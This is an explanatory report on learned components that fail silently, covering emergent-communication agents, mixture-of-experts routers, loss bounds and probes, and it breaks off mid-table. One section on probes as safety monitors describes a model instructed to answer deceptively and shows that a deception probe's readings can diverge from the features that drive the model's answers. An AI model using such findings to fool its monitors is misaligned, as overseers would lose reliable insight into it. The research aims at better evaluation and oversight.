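# Silent failure in learned components: when metrics look healthy but the component has no causal effect

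## What it means for a learned component to fail silently

Many machine-learning systems contain several trained parts, such as a memory that stores earlier events, a router that picks which sub-network handles an input, an encoder that turns an image into numbers for a language model, or a score that ranks patients by risk. Such a part fails silently when its own measurements look healthy but the system's results would be the same without it. The part runs without crashing or raising an error, passes on the right values, and may even predict accurately, so finding out whether it affects the results takes a separate test.

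### Two agents that signal without listening

A small, well-understood case comes from research on emergent communication, in which neural networks learn to play a game together and can send each other symbols that start out with no meaning. Researchers often took a match between an agent's messages and what that agent saw or did as a sign of success. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents whose messages matched in this way even though the agents were not communicating.

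In each round of the game, both agents see two payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. An agent chosen by coin flip sends one symbol from a small fixed set, the other replies with a symbol of its own, and then both act at the same time and collect their rewards. The symbols don't directly affect the rewards, and the agents' interests only partly overlap. The tables had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten symbols respectively. Each pair trained for 250,000 episodes by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that led to high reward.

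With the same tables in every round, no signaling developed. Lowe and colleagues then drew fresh random tables each round, which made the other agent's move harder to predict, and now the messages did line up with actions. Their main measure was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

This measure is zero when the message carries no information about the action. Agents that sent random symbols scored between 0.001 and 0.016, while trained agents scored between about 0.2 and 0.54. Messages also seemed informative in plots of the learned behaviour, where one agent clearly signalled its next move.

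Lowe and colleagues define *positive signaling* as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does. *Positive listening* requires at least one message that makes the receiving agent behave differently than it would on receiving a vector of zeros. One would expect signaling to develop only where there is listening, since informing a partner that never reacts brings no reward.

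Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) to measure listening. In each round, they hold fixed everything else the receiver sees, feed it each possible symbol in turn, and record the probabilities of its actions. CIC is the mutual information between symbol and action within a round, averaged over 1,000 test rounds. Measuring within rounds matters because the best response to a symbol depends on the payoff tables, so real reactions can cancel out in a correlation pooled over all rounds. On their reported scale, a receiver that never reacts scores the natural logarithm of the number of symbols instead of zero, so the minimum score varies with the size of the game.

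They also trained new agents with scrambled messages: each agent received a random symbol in place of the one its partner had sent.

| Actions per agent | Speaker consistency, normal | Speaker consistency, scrambled | CIC (no-effect floor) | Reward, normal | Reward, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 1.408 (1.386) | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 1.797 (1.792) | 1.63 | 1.60 |
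| 8 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 2.303 (2.303) | 1.12 | 1.13 |

CIC was within two per cent of its minimum in 89.3% of the two-action rounds and 99.9% of the eight-action rounds. Agents therefore listened a little in the two-action game, but this brought no measurable gain in reward, since the differences between normal and scrambled training were far smaller than the error of roughly 0.1. Speaker consistency persisted under scrambling, even though messages in that condition could not have informed anyone.

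The signaling was a by-product of the network's design. Each agent computed its action and its message from the same hidden layer, which training had sorted by intended action, so almost anything computed from that layer will correlate with the action. When Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, speaker consistency was still 0.171, 0.428 and 0.686 in the three games. When they used a separate network to compute messages, it fell to 0.028, 0.124 and 0.020.

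The receivers had little to gain from the messages. A separate network trained to predict the partner's action did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained the information. Inspecting the receivers' weights would not have exposed the problem either, since the weights on the message inputs were about as large as those on the payoffs.

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this can happen wherever actions and messages share layers, but they do not claim that it happens often. It does not happen in every system. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language-model agents that exchange numbers while playing games, reports that the agents' decisions varied with the messages they received but were unaffected by unstructured noise in the same format.

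### The terms

The message channel in this game is a *learned component*, a part of a system that was trained and that passes its output to the rest of the system. Other examples are memories, routers, encoders, risk scores, and the latent reasoning steps (vectors in place of written-out thoughts) that some models compute but don't use. The *outcome* is the result the component is meant to improve, which in this game is reward. A *local metric* measures the component's own activity or quality. Examples include speaker consistency, *utilisation* (such as the share of memory slots in use) and *integrity* (whether stored or transmitted values arrive unaltered).

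A component's *causal effect* is the change in outcome when we change the component's output and hold everything else fixed. A component *fails silently* when its local metrics look healthy but its causal effect is zero or too small to matter.

An *ablation* removes or disables a component to see what changes. Many tests substitute a *replacement* for the real output, such as zeros, an average, noise, or the output from another case, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Lowe and colleagues warn against setting messages to zero after training, because networks work badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and performance may drop even if the messages carried nothing useful. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that a channel brings extra capacity, which may help the agents learn even if none of its messages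 ever matter.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. One example is the claim that the receiver would have acted the same way in this round if it had seen symbol 3 instead of symbol 1.

Causal theory uses different notation for observing a component's output and setting it. P(y | z) is the probability of outcome y in cases where the component outputs z. P(y | do(z)) is the probability of y when someone sets the output to z, whatever the component would have produced.

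Association and causal effect can differ a great deal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a woman has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on other days. If she decides whether to eat one regardless of the usual causes, the probability is 0.26 either way. Lowe's payoff tables are a similar common cause. They influence both the message and the two agents' actions, so messages and actions are correlated even where changing a message has no effect.

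### Inert, redundant, dormant

A component can lack an effect for different reasons, and they call for different responses.

An *inert* component has no effect under any condition. Most of New York's pedestrian crossing buttons are inert. *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button* (Luo, 2004) reported that the city deactivated them when computer-controlled signals arrived but left them in place under signs with instructions to press them. A city official said about 100 of 1,000 still work, according to Popular Science's *3 buttons that don’t actually do anything*.

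A *redundant* component has no effect, but only because another part supplies the same thing. For example, two children throw rocks at a window and both hit it at once, each hard enough to break it. The window would still break if one rock were removed, but not if both were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a trickier variant in which the second child throws only if the first does not, so the backup is invisible until someone removes the original.

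A *dormant* component has no effect in the conditions tested but does have one in others. Popular Science relays a report that crossing buttons in central London are unnecessary during the day, when there are many pedestrians. BBC's *Does pressing the pedestrian crossing button actually do anything?* found that people at one junction near Regent Street wait 105 seconds whether or not anyone presses the button. At standalone crossings, the button does stop the traffic. Timing a junction at midday would not distinguish a dead button from one that works only at night.

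Lowe's message channel is hard to classify as redundant or inert. Its messages duplicated information in the payoff tables, which suggests it was redundant. But the agents never needed the messages in training, so they may not have learned to use them. If so, hiding the tables would not give the channel an effect, and "inert" would be more accurate.

### Presence and content

The *presence effect* of a learned component is the effect of having its output there in some form, and the *content effect* is the effect of the particular information the output carries. Similarly, a patient who takes a pill may feel better because of having taken a pill at all, or because of the drug in it.

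Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated the two for language-model agents that pass internal vectors to each other instead of text. They ran the receiving agent with no message, with a message the sender had produced for a different problem, and with the message for the problem at hand. The total effect on accuracy then splits exactly:

(own message − no message) = (other problem's message − no message) + (own message − other problem's message)

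The first term on the right is the presence effect and the second is the content effect. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school arithmetic problems, the presence effect was −6.17 percentage points and the content effect was +5.17, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The messages carried useful information, but receiving any message at all did slightly more harm than the information did good. Because the two effects nearly cancel, the total was only −1.00 points, which makes the channel look as if it does almost nothing.

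On competition mathematics, the same model gained 15.00 points. A message about a different problem accounted for 8.33 of them, and the right content added only 6.67. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 10.00 points, 8.13 of them from the presence of a message, and its content effect was not distinguishable from zero. These two results rest on only 60 and 40 problems, respectively. A message about another mathematics problem may also carry generally useful hints about mathematics, so "presence" here means the presence of a message of the usual kind, not an empty one.

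The definition of positive listening compares the receiver's response to a real message with its response to a vector of zeros, so a receiver can meet it by detecting that a message is present, without using the content. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tightened the definition to *listening with sensitivity*, which is closer to a test of content because it requires the receiver's action to differ from what it would be under some number of alternative messages.

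### What the term leaves out

A component that makes outputs visibly worse has a causal effect, and ordinary performance metrics will usually reveal it. A model that degrades as its data change still affects the outcome, but performs worse than before. This decline can also go unnoticed. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes models that learn from synthetic text or other feedback nobody can check, and whose outputs lose diversity while validation scores stay normal. A system that games its score has a strong effect on that score, but the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

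Some authors use "silent" more broadly, for wrong output without a warning. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses it for coding agents that submit a patch in all five attempts at a task but never solve it. Those agents completely determine the outcome, so their failures are not silent in the sense used in this report, where the component has no causal effect.

### Why it matters

The most obvious harm from a silent failure is waste. A memory or an extra agent uses computing time on every run, and engineers have to maintain it. Even when the system as a whole helps, the benefit may come from a different part. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, gave small code-writing models another try at 40 hard cases. The models passed the public tests on 10 cases with real information about their errors, and on 12 with a placebo that had the same form but no relevant content. İşcan did not test whether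 the two are equivalent, so this does not prove the error information worthless. But the 10 successes cannot be credited to that information, and a developer might do as well to use the same computing time for blind retries.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they credit a new component for a gain. They often introduce the component along with better tuning, and if the tuning accounts for 90% of the gain, as in an example from *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), the component contributes little. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted 73 claims of a new architectural or training idea in 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only 19 had a controlled comparison with and without the idea, another 20 had a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had none. Language models did the labeling, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain,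 and an untested claim may still be true. But there is reason to doubt the untested claims. Türkoğlu cites work by Narang and colleagues, who tried many proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard language-model design, in one shared implementation and found that most did not improve performance.

Silent failure is most worrying in safeguards, because people take risks in reliance on them. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which documents a memory system for AI agents, gives the example of a guard condition that never passes but raises no error and still appears in test coverage and in traces of which code can run. The usual checks show whether someone has implemented a safeguard and whether the program can reach it, but not whether it works. Companies have had the same problem with backups that ran on schedule but could not be restored.

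Safeguards that work can still cover less than people assume. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system with thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks. The tests and checks kept 87% of known incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a component has failed silently can proceed as follows:

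1. State the claim: which component should improve which outcome, and under what conditions.
2. Choose the comparison, and what to put in place of the component's output.
3. Measure the change in outcome, along with how much outcomes vary when nothing changes.
4. If there is no clear effect, work out whether the component is inert, redundant or dormant, or whether the test was too weak to tell.
5. Find the cause.
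6. Repair the component, remove it, or keep it for a stated reason.

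## Why the usual metrics can look healthy

Engineers mostly monitor a learned component with four kinds of metric: utilisation, integrity, loss and accuracy. Each can reach its best possible value even when the system ignores the component. Let the system's outcome be y = g(x, z), where z is the component's output and x is every other input. The system ignores the component if changing z never changes g(x, z). These metrics don't test for this because they are computed without changing z.

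### Utilisation

The most carefully specified utilisation metric comes from mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts layer contains N sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one or a few of them. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) introduced a version in which the router computes a probability for each expert and sends the token to the most probable one. The layer then multiplies that expert's output by its probability.

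A router may send most tokens to a handful of experts, so designers add a penalty to the training loss:

balancing loss = α N Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives expert i over the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Fedus and colleagues used α = 0.01. N Σ f_i P_i equals 1 when all experts get equal shares (f_i = P_i = 1/N), and N when one expert gets every token with probability 1. Training lowers the penalty by moving probability away from the experts that receive many tokens.

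The formula for the balancing loss doesn't include the experts' outputs. If every expert returned only zeros, each token would pass to the next layer unchanged, because the layer adds its output to a copy of the token's representation that bypasses the experts. The router could still spread tokens evenly, giving the same balancing loss as in a working model. The experts could also be useful but exact copies of each other, with the router giving them all nearly equal probabilities. The router's choice between experts would then make no difference, even though the layer as a whole would. Since training minimises the balancing loss directly, a good value mainly shows that the optimiser succeeded on that term.

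The formula is also an imperfect measure of balance. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing doesn't give the lowest possible score. With two experts, for example, the router might send three quarters of the tokens to expert 1 with a probability just over 0.5 and the rest to expert 2 with probability 1. Then P_1 is about 0.375 and P_2 about 0.625, so the score is about 2 × (0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.625) = 0.875. This is lower than the score of 1 for a perfectly even split, even though expert 1 receives three times as many tokens as expert 2.

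Much of the reason for balancing load across experts is hardware efficiency. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) explain in *ST-MoE* that an even spread of tokens keeps all the processors busy. Each expert has a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond it skip the layer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the balancing loss must also prevent collapse onto a few experts, and that these aims can conflict because a model may need uneven specialisation while the hardware runs best with even load.

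Some evidence suggests that routers can be balanced without routing usefully. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found that the balancing loss cut the imbalance between experts from around 10% to under 0.4%, but concluded that the router was still in effect assigning inputs at random. The balancing loss can also affect what the router learns. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared it with a method that balances load by adjusting a bias term and sends no balancing gradient to the router. The router keeps one weight vector per expert, and the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. More similar vectors make it harder for the router to distinguish inputs, although this comparison alone doesn't show that the model performs worse.

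Two papers from November 2026 compare utilisation with performance directly. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, generated data from a known number of groups, each with its own linear rule, and fitted 16 experts to it. They measured the effective number of experts:

n_eff = 1 / Σ ρ_i²

where ρ_i is the router's average weight on expert i. This is 16 if all experts get equal weight and 1 if a single expert gets all of it. When f_i = P_i, the sum N Σ f_i P_i is simply N/n_eff, so lowering the balancing loss is the same thing as raising n_eff.

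With no penalty and equally common groups, n_eff was 6.09, almost exactly the true number of groups, and every run fitted the data successfully. With unequal groups, 85% of runs succeeded. Candocia and colleagues then added a penalty for uneven use. A mild penalty weight of 0.1 raised n_eff without changing the success rate. Stronger penalties raised n_eff further, but at weights of 0.4 and above only 25% to 45% of runs succeeded. So higher utilisation went with equal or worse results. The heavily balanced models still needed nearly all their experts when the researchers tried pruning them, so this isn't a case of silent failure. The experiment also used small linear experts and a fixed training budget, and large language models may behave differently.

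Veselý and Jitaru (2026) provide a more direct counterexample in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* They combined the predictions of 2 to 32 small networks, or experts, on two image tasks and two tabular ones. Some of their systems had no router and gave every expert the same fixed weight, so expert usage was 100% by definition. These systems did worse than those with a learned router on all four tasks. A router that always outputs equal weights would behave the same as having no router, and would also get a perfect usage score.

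The share of memory slots in use has the same weakness. A program that writes random numbers into every slot scores 100%.

### Integrity

A typical integrity check writes values to a memory, reads them back and reports the share that match.

In that check, the test program reads the memory, and the part of the system that is supposed to act on it isn't involved. For example, an assistant might save each user's preferences, retrieve the right ones for every request and put them at the top of the prompt. If another piece of code then shortens long prompts by cutting from the top, every preference on a long prompt is stored and retrieved perfectly, but none of them reaches the language model. Checking the final prompt would catch this fault, but not a model that receives the preferences and ignores them. Similarly, in the signalling game, each symbol arrived exactly as the partner sent it, but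 the receiving agents hardly reacted.

A value can also arrive intact in a form that the receiver can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's code. By the standard mathematical definition of information, these messages contain a lot of it about the enemy's plans, but an analyst who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Something similar can happen when engineers update an encoder but not the model that reads its output. The new vectors arrive without error, but the model wasn't trained to interpret them.

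A failed integrity check is worth fixing, but it doesn't prove that the component has no effect. For example, a memory that keeps rough summaries will fail an exact read-back test but may still improve decisions.

### Loss

The training loss can also look healthy when the system ignores a component. The loss measures the predictions of the whole system, so it should be higher if the ignored component supplies useful information. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) derived the size of this difference for models that answer questions about images, and it can be very small.

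Let Q be a question, V the image it is about and A the correct answer. The model assigns the answer a probability p(A | Q, V), and its loss is the average of −log p(A | Q, V), which is low when the model gives correct answers high probability. The derivation assumes a model flexible enough to represent any distribution of answers, and goes as follows:

1. Fix the information c on which the model bases its prediction. Let p be the true distribution of answers given c, and r the distribution that the model predicts. The expected loss is H(p) + KL(p ‖ r). The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The divergence KL(p ‖ r) is never negative, and is zero only when r = p. So the lowest achievable loss is H(p), and the model reaches it by predicting the true distribution.
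2. A model that uses the image has c = (q, v). Averaging over the data, its lowest loss is H(A | Q, V).
3. A model that ignores the image must make the same prediction for every image, so it has only c = q. Its lowest loss is H(A | Q).
4. The difference is H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q) measures how much the image V reduces uncertainty about the answer A when the question Q is already known. It can be small even when images are detailed, because the answer can often be predicted from the question alone.

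Take yes/no questions where the text alone makes one answer 90% likely, and text and image together make one answer 95% likely. The uncertainty for a 90/10 split is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

and for a 95/5 split it is 0.286 bits. A model that never looks at the image therefore loses only 0.469 − 0.286 = 0.183 bits per answer. In this example the image agrees with the text's guess in 17 cases out of 18, and in the remaining case it makes the opposite answer 95% likely. That remaining case may be the reason for having the image at all, as with a scan that shows an unexpected tumour. If the answer is a sentence of 20 tokens and the engineers track average loss per token, the gap shrinks to about 0.009 bits, which would be easy to miss on a training curve.

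Ahmed and colleagues say explicitly that this result shows only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores the image, not that training will produce one. They suspect that training tends to produce such a model, because the language part starts out well trained and can account for most answers before the image pathway has learned much, but the proposition doesn't depend on this.

In principle, the loss can also show that a model uses the image. No model that ignores the image can have an expected loss below H(A | Q), so a model that gets below it on fresh data must be using the image. But nobody knows H(A | Q) for real data. An engineer can estimate it with the loss of a text-only model, but that loss will be at or above H(A | Q), so another model could beat it just by modeling the text better, without using the image.

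It is also hard to measure how much the text of real questions reveals about their answers. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five commercial and open models without the images, and at least one model answered correctly on 46.1% of them. This is weak evidence that the images are often unnecessary, because the figure for multiple-choice questions was 61.0%, and five models guessing independently at random would have reached 69.9%. The gain in accuracy from seeing the image is more informative. It ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points depending on the subject area and model, so loss may be a decent guide in some areas and nearly useless in others.

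The derivation doesn't depend on anything special about images. For any component output Z, other input X and target Y, the best system that ignores the component loses I(Y; Z | X). (Posterior collapse, where a generative model learns to ignore its own latent code, is a related problem.)

In many systems, the component computes its output Z from an input X that the rest of the system also receives. For example, Z might be a summary of a conversation that is still in the prompt, or latent reasoning steps that a model computes from a question that is still in its input. If Z = h(X) for some fixed function h, then Z adds no information about the target Y beyond what X already provides, and H(Y | X, Z) = H(Y | X). A system with unlimited capacity could reach the lowest possible loss without using Z, so the loss doesn't show whether the component has any effect.

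A component that adds no information can still help a real model, because real models have limited capacity. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are random bits and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier that sees only x₁ and x₂ gets at most three of the four combinations right, and logistic regression on the same inputs can't get its average loss below one bit, the loss from predicting 50% every time. If a component also supplies the product x₁x₂, the classifier can be perfect, because the target equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The product adds no information in the standard sense, but it can reduce the logistic regression's loss by up to one bit.

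*A Theory of Usable Information* makes this precise by measuring how much a predictor from a restricted family can learn from an input. Under that definition, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting the intercepted messages. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from text. This is a good reason to build summaries and reasoning steps, but their value depends on what the rest of the system can already do. A larger model might compute x₁x₂ internally and have no use for the component. We can't tell from the theory whether a given system benefits from its component.

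### Accuracy

Accuracy can refer to the system or to the component, and people sometimes quote one as evidence about the other.

High system accuracy doesn't show which part is responsible. In the yes/no example, a model that ignores every image is right 90% of the time, and it would be right 100% of the time if the text determined every answer. A component can also be accurate when nothing depends on it. For example, a risk score can rank patients perfectly and change nothing if doctors treat everyone the same way.

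Researchers often evaluate a component inside a neural network with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the network's internal state. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using a language model's internal state, that state contains information about parts of speech, but the model may not use it. Suppose the state has two halves, u and z, where z encodes the part of speech perfectly and the next layer has zero weights on z. A probe on the whole state can be 100% accurate even though z has no effect on the output.

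*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, lists other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely correlates with the property being tested, as word frequency does with part of speech. A sufficiently powerful probe can score well by exploiting noise even when the information isn't there.

#### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) proposed removing the information from a model's internal state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's internal state. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no probe did meaningfully better than always guessing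 the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered state.

Deleting anything from a network may damage it, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
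|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Named entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could detect both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT. Removing part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy by about 32 points, far more than removing random directions did, while removing phrase-boundary information did no harm. The result for dependency relations is much less clear, because removing the same number of random directions already destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, although six is too few to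 rule out a correlation.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries. It may use them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so the information may also survive in another form. In these runs, BERT was also given the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, the intact model's accuracy was 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while the random controls scored 57.5% and 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when the task is harder.

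#### Probes as safety monitors

Safety researchers now use probes to detect things like deceptive answers. A linear probe picks out a direction in the model's internal state, and researchers often validate it by pushing the state along that direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A change shows that the push is *sufficient* to alter behaviour, but a hard enough push can do this even along a direction the model doesn't normally rely on. To find out whether the direction is *necessary*, researchers have to remove it and see whether the behaviour goes away.

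Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the internal state of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state into thousands of features, and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

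They then deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. But deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading by 24%, while deleting the shared ones changed it by only 5%. Someone watching the probe would have seen a larger change from the deletion that affected the model's answers less.

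The separation was less clean when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, against 1.0% for random ones, so probe-only features do have some effect. It's not too surprising that features affect the answer when they were chosen because the answer is sensitive to them. The useful finding is that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its effect, at least for this model and task.

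Other work finds similar gaps. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover relations such as which category a thing belongs to from all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the relevant directions often had only a weak effect on the words it predicted. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a probe with the model's own yes/no answers about which of two things causes the other, and found that models can represent the correct answer internally but fail to give it. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, a linear probe on the internal state of an unmodified vision-language model could distinguish suitable images from blank or mismatched ones fairly well (0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the model still answered as if the image supported the question in 45% of the blank and mismatched cases.

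The table sets out what an evaluator can infer from a good value of each metric.

| Metric | What a good value establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | The component's parts are active, and the load on them is fairly even | Whether their outputs differ from each other or affect the outcome |
| Integrity | Storage or transmission didn't corrupt the values | Whether the rest of the system receives them, can interpret them and acts on them |
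| Loss | The system as a whole predicts well. A loss below H(Y \| X) would prove that it uses the component | Whether the component contributed, since H(Y \| X) is usually unknown and the gap may be tiny or zero |
| Accuracy of the component | The component's output, or the internal state, contains the information or something that correlates with it | Whether anything downstream uses that information |
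| Accuracy of the system | The system gets good results on the cases tested | Whether it would get the same results without the component |

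## Choosing what to compare

To find out whether a component matters, an evaluator has to compare the system with some other version of it. There are at least four versions to choose from, and each answers a different question:

- *Does the trained system depend on the component?* Replace the component's output after training.
- *Does the content of its output matter?* Swap outputs between cases, so that each case gets an output of the usual kind with the wrong information.
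- *Did learning help?* Train the system again with a fixed or random version of the component.
- *Is the component worth having?* Train the system again without it, at equal size and computing cost.

Researchers have run all of these comparisons, or close variants, on the routers in mixture-of-experts models. A router sends each token to the experts it scores highest, and the layer combines their outputs, usually weighted by the scores. The results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the comparisons measure different things.

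### Replacing the router after training

Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, replaced routers in a trained image model with random ones. The model cuts each image into patches, and in every other layer a router picks two experts for each patch. The random routers picked every pair of experts with equal probability. Replacing a single router hurt performance little, except in layer 9 and the last two expert layers, 21 and 23. When the researchers replaced the routers in several consecutive layers at once, starting from the bottom of the network, performance dropped quickly.

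Someone who tested only one layer at a time might have concluded that most of the routers did nothing. Two papers from 2026 show the same pattern in language models. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) took three released models and randomised the routing in the deeper half of each network, one layer at a time. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. They concluded that a deep layer's learned choice among its experts adds little over a random one. But their figure is an average over layers, so it could hide a few layers that matter a lot, like layer 21 in the image model.

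Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, shuffled the routers' scores among the experts in different numbers of layers and measured how much accuracy returned when they restored the original routes. On 256 science questions, shuffling one layer caused no consistent loss. Shuffling four layers lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 points. Shuffling all 16 lowered it by 26.6 to 32.8 points, from about 51% to between 18% and 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options. So these models depend heavily on their routing, even though they can do without almost any one router.

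### Swapping the choice for individual tokens

A random router changes the choice of experts, but it also produces weights of an unusual size, which might hurt performance by themselves. Riquelme and colleagues therefore also kept the real router's weights and shuffled which expert got which, to test whether the assignment mattered apart from the size of the weights. This hurt performance as well.

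In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a router's choice of experts one token at a time. They took correct solutions that the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the router's choice of eight experts in the final expert layer with 32 other sets of eight, so every option used the same amount of compute. They scored each set by the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution. The table groups tokens by the average of this probability over the alternatives: above 90% (confident), 50% to 90% (ambiguous), and 50% or less (fragile).

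| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best of the 33 sets | How often the router's choice was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

The choice hardly matters for nearly four fifths of the tokens, because any of these sets predicts the next token almost perfectly. An evaluator who averaged over all tokens could easily miss the effect on the other tokens.

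The choice of experts matters a lot on fragile tokens, but the router doesn't choose well. The gap of 20 points somewhat overstates the problem, since the best of 33 options, picked with hindsight, will beat a typical one even if the options differ only by luck. The rankings are more informative. The router's choice was in the top ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with 30% for a set picked at random from the 33, so it was about as good as a typical alternative. The alternatives all came from the 32 experts (of 128) that the router scored highest for each token, so the experiment doesn't show what a really unsuitable expert would do.

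Yoon and colleagues attribute this to how routers are trained. The training loss depends only on the experts that ran, so it doesn't measure whether a different set would have done better. They also retrained only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and this changed how often the model solved competition problems.

A different choice of experts can also lead to nearly the same result. Wang and colleagues found that merging several specialised models changed the set of chosen experts in 26.5% to 54.3% of cases. But the new experts' combined output pointed in almost the same direction as the old experts' output, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Restoring the old choices did not reliably improve accuracy, so a change in routing is weak evidence of a change in outcomes.

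### Training with a router that doesn't learn

The experiments so far show that trained models depend on their routers, but not that training the routers helped, because the experts learned on whatever tokens those routers sent them. To test whether it helped, researchers have to train the whole model again with a different router.

An early example is hash routing, which assigns every word in the vocabulary to an expert before training and never changes the assignment. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the learned router from Switch Transformers on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. On Reddit comments, with one expert layer of 64 experts, hash routing reached 23.16 and the learned router 23.65. With five expert layers of 16 experts each, the learned router was slightly better, at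 23.00 against 23.21 for hash routing. Even a random assignment of words to experts scored 23.22 in the one-layer model.

Not every fixed rule works, though. When Roller and colleagues assigned tokens to experts by position in the text instead of by word, perplexity was 25.07, no better than the 24.90 of a model without experts.

*Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) compares three kinds of router in small language models with four experts per layer, two of them active. The first was trained as usual, the second kept its random starting weights, and the third got new random weights at every step. The table shows validation perplexity for routers that choose experts for each token and for those that choose once per sequence.

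| Router | Wikipedia, per token | Wikipedia, per sequence | OpenWebText, per token | OpenWebText, per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.907 | 10.666 | 22.632 | 24.980 |
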